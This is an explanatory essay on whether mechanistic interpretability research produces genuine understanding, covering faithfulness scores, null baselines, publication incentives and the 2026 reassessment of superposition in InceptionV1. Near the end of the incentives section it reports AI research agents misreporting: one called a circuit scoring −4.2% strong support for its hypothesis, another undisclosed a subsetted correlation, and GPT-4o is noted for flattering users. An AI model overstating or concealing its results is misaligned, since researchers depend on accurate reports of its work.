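# Does interpretability research produce understanding or publishable artifacts?

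## What interpretability research claims to explain, and how understanding can be tested

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by what happens inside them. Engineers choose a network's general design, and a training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on examples. The finished network may translate text or write code, but its weights come with no description of how it does so. Researchers in "mechanistic" interpretability try to recover the actual steps of the computation. Critics doubt that the field's published explanations do this. They suspect that researchers get as much credit for a persuasive explanation as for a correct one, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a paper.

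### From a prompt to a circuit

To complete the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which change the numbers step by step. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It ends with a score, or logit, for every word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of component, attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. One head might carry information about "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. A neuron is a smaller unit that computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Some neurons might raise the score of "Paris" when information about France arrives.

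A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being about France. One neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the representations of unrelated features overlap. One attempt to separate them uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

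A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A hypothetical circuit for naming capitals might consist of an attention head that moves information about the country to the last position and a group of neurons that map the country to its capital.

To make such a claim, a researcher first chooses the behaviour (naming capitals) and a metric. A common metric is the logit difference, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The researcher then chooses a contrasting input, such as "The capital of Italy is". The two prompts differ only in the country, so comparing them reveals the components that handle the country. The comparison can't reveal a component that recognises the word "capital", because that component behaves the same way on both prompts.

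The researcher then intervenes. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an uninformative value such as an average over many prompts. Activation patching copies a component's activations from the Italian run into the French one. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks or reverses, that component carries information about the country. The researcher repeats this across the network and keeps the components with large effects. Last, the researcher assigns each remaining component a role, often after looking at the inputs to which it responds most strongly. This step relies on human judgement far more than the others.

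### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit is left intact. The circuit's components keep their normal activations, everything else receives corrupted ones, and the researcher computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

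*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and flattery in language models, uses the ratio in this form. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the same ratio but replaces the corrupted run with an "empty circuit", a model without any of its components.

Suppose the full model's logit for "Paris" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "Rome". With activations averaged over many countries, the two logits are equal, so the corrupted score is 0. The circuit alone gives a difference of 3.4. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.85, which just meets the 85% threshold that *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* adopts from Hanna and colleagues. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. A score above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means, in this example, that it favors the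 wrong one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, therefore distinguishes finding a circuit that performs the task well from finding one that behaves like the model.

The number depends on how the researcher corrupts the rest of the network. If the researcher had taken the corrupted activations from the Italian prompt, the corrupted score might have been −4.0, and the same circuit score of 3.4 would give 7.4 / 8.0, or about 0.93. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents this sensitivity in published circuits.

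A circuit can contain nearly all the components of a known circuit and still fail a test of faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components of a well-known circuit researchers had traced by hand, yet scored 0% on faithfulness.

A score of 0.85 does not show that the roles assigned to the components are right, because the calculation depends only on which components are listed. A researcher could rename the head that "carries the country" a head that "carries the language spoken there", and the score would stay at 0.85. The score also does not rule out a second route through the network. To look for one, researchers run the procedure in reverse, corrupting the circuit, leaving the rest alone and measuring how far the model's score falls. If the model still scores 3.0, the circuit accounts for only a quarter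 of the drop from 4.0 to 0, and other components can evidently produce most of the score without it.

Many incompatible explanations can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour without error. On average, 535.8 different assignments of logical operations to neurons fitted each circuit's activations, giving about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When they varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

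These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks.

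### Understanding and artifacts

Here, an artifact is something a research project leaves behind for others to read, run or cite, such as a paper, a circuit diagram, a dictionary of features, a tool or a demonstration. (Statisticians also use the word for a spurious result.) An artifact may or may not convey understanding, since a mistaken diagram of the capitals circuit can look as good as a correct one.

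The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long straight wire partly because the same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because it doesn't affect the field. Such answers hold over a limited range, and a generalisation with a wider range explains more. Hooke's law, for example, stops predicting a spring's force once the spring stretches too far. By this standard, an account of the capitals circuit should let us predict what the model will answer if we replace the activations for France with those for Japan, or rephrase the question.

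Understanding must involve more than this, because anyone with a copy of the network can answer every such question by running it. Henk de Regt's work supplies the missing part. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) ties understanding to the intelligibility of theories, which varies with context and over time. In de Regt's later formulation, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands the capitals circuit can predict roughly what damage to the country-carrying head will do before running the network.

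However, intelligibility alone is easy to achieve. De Regt also requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent, but the review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories seem able to meet all these conditions. The complaint against interpretability is similar. Understanding therefore has to meet both Woodward's demand and de Regt's. It is the ability to answer new what-if questions correctly using an account that a person can follow.

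### Four tests

An explanation that provides understanding should remain stable under reasonable changes to the analysis, outperform null and simple baselines, predict new cases, and withstand comparison with rival explanations.

An explanation is stable if it holds up under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed, sample of prompts or exact cut-off for keeping a component. If each new sample of countries turns up a different head, the first diagram described its sample rather than the model. But a new contrasting prompt may rightly produce a different circuit because it changes the question, so a critic has to show that the change they made left the question the same.

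A null baseline is the same analysis run on material where there is nothing to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently significant brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper applies a similar test to linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a labelled property from a model's activations. It trains probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using activations from BERT, an older language model, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

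The test behind that verdict counts the random copies that score at least as well as the real model, adds one, and divides by the number of copies plus one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible result is 1/101, or about 0.01. A null baseline can also support a finding. In the last layers of another small model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places clearly outperformed their random counterparts.

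The choice of null matters as much as the arithmetic. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. This shows that not just any subset of that size would do as well, but another well-chosen subset might. Comparison with a simple baseline tests whether a simpler, ordinary method does the same task as well. If a linear probe flags harmful prompts as reliably as an elaborate feature dictionary, the dictionary has added nothing to that task, though it may be useful for other things.

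The most direct way to check what-if answers is to predict new cases, especially out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the data the researcher used to fit the account. A model's mistakes are demanding test cases. If a model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a circuit that explains how it names capitals should give Sydney too. A high average score can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce such mistakes, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

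When several explanations fit a network's behaviour, researchers need interventions to distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and the pair all reproduce this behaviour perfectly. Preferring small circuits does not identify the right one, since A and B are interchangeable. Interventions do. When B is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but "A alone" predicts 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out "B alone" in the same way, leaving only the pair. A researcher who had stopped at the faithfulness score could have published "A computes the answer" with a perfect score. The paper acknowledges that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

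Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This reply works if the goal is only to change a model's output, but it is much weaker as a defence of the claim that a particular attention head performs a particular step, because the competing explanations contradict that claim.

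### A microprocessor as a test case

In ordinary interpretability research, no one has the right answer to compare an explanation with. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system whose workings were already known. The system was the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, which engineers understand from its overall logic down to its 3,510 transistors. A simulator recorded the state of every transistor while the chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as behaviours and the transistors roughly as neurons.

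Jonas and Kording began with lesions, the counterpart of ablation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the rest sometimes stopped only one game, so a hasty investigator could have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this reading grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the ones they examined did not directly set it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity recovered real signals, including the chip's clock, but gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

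The claim about the Donkey Kong transistor would pass a test of stability, because the simulated chip is deterministic and the same lesion stops the same game every time. But the claim fails on new cases, since Jonas and Kording judge that such findings are unlikely to carry over to other games. A rival explanation based on the adder also accounts for the lesion, and for much else. A satisfying account of the chip would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, operates on numbers in its registers and moves on to the next instruction. A student who knows this can work out what the chip will do with a new program.

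Jonas and Kording caution that brains differ from processors in many ways, and they do not conclude that lesions are useless. They suggest that the lesions could have given more meaningful results if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the games exercised too many functions at once. Circuit researchers also try to isolate one function when they choose two prompts that differ only in the name of a country.

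## The argument that incentives favour a good story

Mistaken explanations such as the "Donkey Kong transistor" can be stable, detailed and easy to follow. Critics of interpretability argue that the way the field publishes and rewards research lets too many of them through. The argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers and readers mostly judge the narrative in a paper, not the code and data behind it.
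2. Researchers gain little from replicating a result or publishing a negative one.
3. No external score exposes a wrong explanation.
4. Analysts have enough freedom in their choices to reach a positive result.

If all four premises hold, published claims will tend to go further than their evidence. The premises come from different critics, and some have much better support than others.

### What reviewers can see

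Conference reviewers have a few weeks to assess a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, does not require authors to release their code. Its checklist, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes, does require some reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as detailed instructions or access to the model. But few reviewers have time to reproduce them.

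In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested what turns up when someone checks a study's code and data as well as its written report. They built an AI agent on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gave it all three, and had it rerun the work for 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. AI agents had produced the other 20. Ten of these tried to replicate known results, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

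The agent checked a list of yes-or-no items. For coherence, it checked whether the conclusions matched the recorded results, whether the code followed the plan, and whether the report justified its choices and included any measure of uncertainty. For reproducibility, it checked whether the code ran and whether a new attempt, made without access to the original report, gave results within 5% of the original. It also tested each finding on at least one new model or example. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed each time.

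Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per output to go through the same checklist by hand. They found 87 problems. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the humans had missed. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper. In an agent-written study of how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing randomly chosen components.

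These headline figures make the outputs look worse than an item-by-item count does, because an output was marked as failing if it failed a single item in one of three runs. Human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks on average, and the two agent-written groups passed about 75%. Many failures were ordinary software errors, such as missing packages, trouble loading a model or arrays of the wrong shape. The reproducibility checklist also penalised duplicated code, an item on which the agent and the human experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. The three human experts had helped write the study, and each output was assessed by only one of them. Bai and colleagues did not put research from other fields through the same procedure, so their results can't show that interpretability is worse than the rest of machine learning.

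Bai and colleagues gave one version of the evaluator only the final report, and let another read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, which supports the claim that a report alone is a poor guide to the work behind it. However, the restricted evaluators erred mainly by failing too many items, so the experiment does not support the claim that a good story wins readers over.

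### What checking earns

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers under pressure to publish novel papers get little prestige or career benefit from what it calls "cleaning work". Schaeffer and colleagues give examples from elsewhere in machine learning. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had outperformed only a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter, saying that the research community would not value a publication about it. A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as that paper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdote, because peer-reviewed evidence about what happens after publication is scarce.

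The NeurIPS organisers accept much of this diagnosis. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* concedes that the usual standard of novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies. To address this, the organisers are making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, an official track of the December 2026 conference. They promise to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation.

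The track will help interpretability less than it might seem. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, accepted studies appear in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings. They must also concern work that a top conference or journal has published since 2025. This rule excludes replications of a famous circuit from 2023 or of anything that appeared only as a blog post.

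Checking is poorly rewarded, but some researchers still report negative results, including people with the most invested in a method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, though in a post rather than a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues also grant that critical papers sometimes reach the main track of a conference and even win awards. One that won in 2021 questioned whether a branch of machine learning had made the progress claimed for it.

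### What would expose a wrong explanation

Users of a bad translation system soon see its mistakes, but a wrong account of a circuit has no such visible consequence. Lan and colleagues open with a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and the conflict lasted until a third paper reconciled them.

The field's own scores fill only part of this gap. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds cases where the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour less well on held-out inputs. In some cases, the worse circuit also outscores a reference circuit from a benchmark where the mechanism is known. This happens because the score is measured with the rest of the network corrupted, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

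Other researchers might test an explanation by building on it and finding out whether it holds. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how often that happened in natural language processing up to 2023. They assembled a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Interpretability papers were well cited. A randomly chosen one from 2023, for instance, had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation.

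Researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Citing a finding as background doesn't test it. Building a new method on it does to some extent, though the method can work even if the explanation that inspired it is wrong. Mosbach and colleagues found that over a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods.

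Of the survey's 138 respondents, 133 called interpretability work important, more than the field's critics would expect. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, 10% of the answers mentioned the lack of agreed, reliable methods, which leaves it unclear how to evaluate the work. They define interpretability broadly, to include almost any attempt to understand language models more deeply, and they leave out the general machine learning conferences and online forums where much mechanistic research appears, so the study is better evidence about the research community around the field before 2024 than about work on circuits.

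The argument is stronger for claims that are hard to check. Anyone can test the claim that a tool detects harmful prompts by counting the prompts it misses and comparing it with a simple baseline. There is no such count for the claim that a particular attention head carries out a particular step, except in the few networks whose mechanism is already known.

### Room to choose

Tracing a circuit involves a choice at every step, from the prompts to the final cut-off. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring a model's output in probabilities instead of logits can change how components rank in importance, and that different choices can produce very different circuits that look equally plausible. Even on a single task, Mahale (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity* that two defensible sets of choices led to different statements about the model in 73.2% of pairs.

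Researchers can also choose tasks that make for a good story. In a 2023 series of posts, which Lan and colleagues cite on cherry-picking, Stephen Casper objected that the researchers behind prominent papers had studied simple tasks without explaining why they chose them. A researcher who tries five tasks and reports only the one with a tidy circuit may describe that circuit accurately, but gives a misleading picture of how often networks contain tidy circuits. Casper also thought the tasks were too easy, since a person could guess the mechanism in advance, but found most of the papers' accounts of the mechanisms fairly convincing.

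Freedom to choose settings does not show that anyone used it to get a better result. In one of Bai and colleagues' agent-written studies, on how a model completes acronyms, the agent computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so the undisclosed choice was a fault, but it made the finding look weaker. Researchers can also limit this freedom by fixing the settings before seeing any results, or by reporting how the answer changes across many settings.

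### Corrections without retractions

A journal can retract or correct a paper, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally can do neither. The conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, no procedure for attaching an erratum, and no way to make authors withdraw. Schaeffer and colleagues call voluntary withdrawal "culturally abnormal", even when authors admit a mistake. They do not name a retracted circuit paper, and it is unclear whether one has ever been formally retracted. Either way, a reader can infer almost nothing about whether a circuit paper is sound from the fact that it has not been retracted.

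Corrections to interpretability claims arrive through later papers and posts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in a self-published essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on an Anthropic research blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) retested researchers' reasons for no longer studying individual neurons and found them weaker than the field had assumed. Such corrections can also be disputed. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

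Posts are quick and anyone can read them, but most conferences have no official way to display them beside the papers they correct. Researchers can therefore keep relying on an error after someone has corrected it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an equation in an influential OpenAI paper that turned out to be only a loose upper bound. Several later studies had relied on it, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether those studies' results change.

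Lan and colleagues propose an online platform to collect the replications, negative results, criticisms and half-finished experiments now scattered across forums and social media. Users would debate and revise minimum guidelines, such as running every method on a null baseline, testing on random as well as hand-picked examples, and corrupting the prompts in several ways. Each claim would link to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them, which is roughly what readers of the OpenAI equation lacked.

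One objection is that if a technique steers a model well, nobody needs to audit the theory behind it. Lan and colleagues answer that "well" needs a definition, and that the benchmark used to define it may not resemble the conditions in which people use the model. Another objection is that standards would stifle a young field. They reply that the guidelines should be few and open to revision, and that passing them should not count as proof of quality. The greater difficulty is that the platform has not yet gathered users and would depend on the same checking work that researchers have little reason to do. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would give researchers a reason, much as programmers use their public code to find jobs.

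### Saliency maps and attention weights

Interpretability had similar trouble before researchers began tracing circuits in language models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and these often look right to a person. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods passed this test, but some popular ones produced much the same maps as before, so their output could not reflect what the network had learned. The test needed no new theory, and the methods' inventors could have run it themselves.

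The dispute over attention weights ended less clearly. These weights set how much a model draws on each word of its input, and many papers presented the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a prediction. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different weights could often produce almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that changing the attention weights of a trained model does not show that training could have produced the changed weights, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both pairs had run experiments, but they disagreed about what result would show that attention fails as an explanation.

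### The critics and the defence

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) present saliency maps as the first in a series of disappointing results. Another is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. They also cite DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, where months of work on one task produced an explanation that held up only partly when the task's format changed. They conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get fewer resources. They also doubt that it could succeed even in principle, because the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes and any account short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise.

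However, a list of failures does not give a failure rate, and this one does not include findings that survived. Hendrycks and Hiscott also promote an alternative that Hendrycks has helped to develop, representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons at once.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people designed them and can inspect every part. Potts also cites practical gains. In 2013 a new way of visualising image networks helped its inventors build a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, later led to improvements in a rival to the transformer. But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and successes under such a broad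 definition are weaker evidence about whether published circuits are correct.

On safety, Potts concedes most of the critics' case. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that the field had no safety successes yet. For the near term, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour, while investing in interpretability for later. Potts and the critics differed over whether the field's record justified that investment.

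The critics and the researchers also overlap. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In AxBench, a paper by researchers Potts advises, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. After other researchers published a rebuttal, Potts defended his advisees in a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

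This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers care only about a good story. A field can still reward such stories without anyone intending it, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotes and general facts about conferences, and none of it shows why a particular researcher made a particular choice. Whether a published claim goes further than its evidence is a separate question, which anyone with the model, the data and enough time can investigate.

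Even AI agents, which have no careers to advance, can overclaim. One agent in Bai and colleagues' sample tried to replicate a known circuit in GPT-2. Its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, but the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

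## The car detector among dog neurons, a founding example withdrawn in 2026

Cammarata's essay rejects evidence for superposition that comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. Olah, Cammarata and their OpenAI colleagues studied the network one neuron at a time in *Zoom In* (2020). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls this research the original project of mechanistic interpretability.

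### A car spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found a car-detecting neuron in a middle layer of the network. It responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. It fed into a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, and the researchers found no pure car detector in that layer.

They called this superposition. A network has a limited number of neurons, and cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so the network could use fewer neurons by storing "car" as a pattern across several dog neurons. A neuron in a later layer would then detect the car by taking a weighted sum of those neurons' activations that is high for the car pattern and near zero for a dog.

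The circuit seemed to explain why many neurons were hard to read. These polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known one in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the car circuit, the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed the car with dogs, which suggested that the mixing served a purpose and was not just a failure to separate the concepts. Olah and colleagues pointed out that this made research harder, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. They hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" the network into pure features.

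### Why overlap can pay

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic showed that networks can learn superposition. They trained toy models, very small networks fed artificial data, to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. The idea works even with two features and one number, $h$. Let $x_{\text{car}}$ and $x_{\text{dog}}$ be 1 if the picture contains a car or a dog, and 0 otherwise:

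$$h = x_{\text{car}} - x_{\text{dog}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{car}} = \max(0,\, h), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{dog}} = \max(0,\, -h)$$

A car alone gives $h = 1$ and a dog alone gives $h = -1$, and the network restores each correctly. If both appear, $h$ is 0 and the network misses both. Suppose each appears independently in a share $p$ of pictures. Sharing the number then causes an average of $2p^2$ misses per picture, while reserving it for dogs misses every car, which averages $p$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half, and it causes 50 times fewer misses when each appears in 1% of pictures. The toy models likewise stored more features than they had numbers for when features were rare.

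The car circuit and the toy models gave researchers a reason to stop interpreting neurons directly. If neurons hold arbitrary mixtures of features, researchers have to decompose the activations before studying them, and sparse autoencoders became the usual tool for this. The explanation also reached a general audience through a popular blog post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which starts from the cat-and-car neuron and presents the toy models as the reason it exists.

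### Nothing reads the combination

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls both vision examples errors. If the network had stored the car signal in the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity, as the two outputs do in the toy example. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this. He adds that the circuit was the only one of its kind he and Olah ever found, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

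In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. One was that later neurons use them sensibly, for example to build circles and spirals. The same check would have raised the problem with the car detector. The paper describes the car's connections into the dog neurons but names no later neuron that recovers the car from them.

The essay replaces each earlier interpretation with a new one. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace and ablate the circuit and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs dominated the earlier analysis because the training photographs contained so many of them. Cars also face the camera, and the signal feeds later circuits for both cars and dogs. On the new account,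 neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the front of a car.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues considered whether the neuron responds to a feature that cats and cars share, and ruled it out. They relied on feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, and their images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata's team used a newer version of it, which keeps the generated image's effect on the network closer to that of real photographs. They also looked at what pushes the neuron's activation furthest below zero, and found round things.

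The new readings therefore need the same scrutiny as the old ones. "V shape" is loose enough to fit many pictures after the fact. In 2020 the team tested the curve detectors on artificial drawings of curves, and a similar test would work here. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, a plain drawn V should excite it and a round-faced cat should not. If the "dog" neurons detect objects facing the camera, a car seen from the side should excite them much less than the same car seen from the front.

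### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining polysemantic neurons result from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range spreads during training in small steps, each related to the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

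A determined reader can link almost any two things in a few steps. 雷峰网 gives another of the essay's examples, a neuron whose responses spread from rapeseed flowers to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Training records can separate a real history from an invented one, because they show whether the neuron responded to "iy" before "diy". Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has watched neurons develop.

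The best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 comes from comparing two versions of the network. Researchers could interpret almost none of the last layer's neurons in the original. Cammarata trained a version with modern design improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Networks with the original design were still hard to interpret when he retrained them, so better tools can't account for the whole difference. The two versions are the same size, so a shortage of neurons can't account for it either.

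He also trained the modern version across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks drew coarser distinctions, with one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. In a harsher test reported by 雷峰网, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten remained readable, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors.

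### From 1.7% to 90%

A neuron can respond to different things when its activation is positive and when it is negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

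The two projects measured different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, a much older model. The percentage is the share of neurons whose explanation captured more than half the variation in their activations, including weak ones. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the count as 5,203 of 307,000. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one main job, allowing for small related offshoots.

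A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. Cammarata describes one that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It mainly responds to one thing, but the explanation "the *Titanic*" might still miss most of the variation in its activations. Finding out how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from cleaner models, better tools or an easier question would require applying the same measure to both models.

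Cammarata labels the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on the threshold chosen for "one thing". He kept a rough figure partly because early reviewers wanted one. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

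### Predicting when a neuron fires

The essay's companion paper puts the descriptions to a test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model then received only the description and had to use it in three ways:

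- **Detection.** It judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, put the predicted values in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The answer was 73% of the most that could be repaired.
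- **Synthesis.** It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

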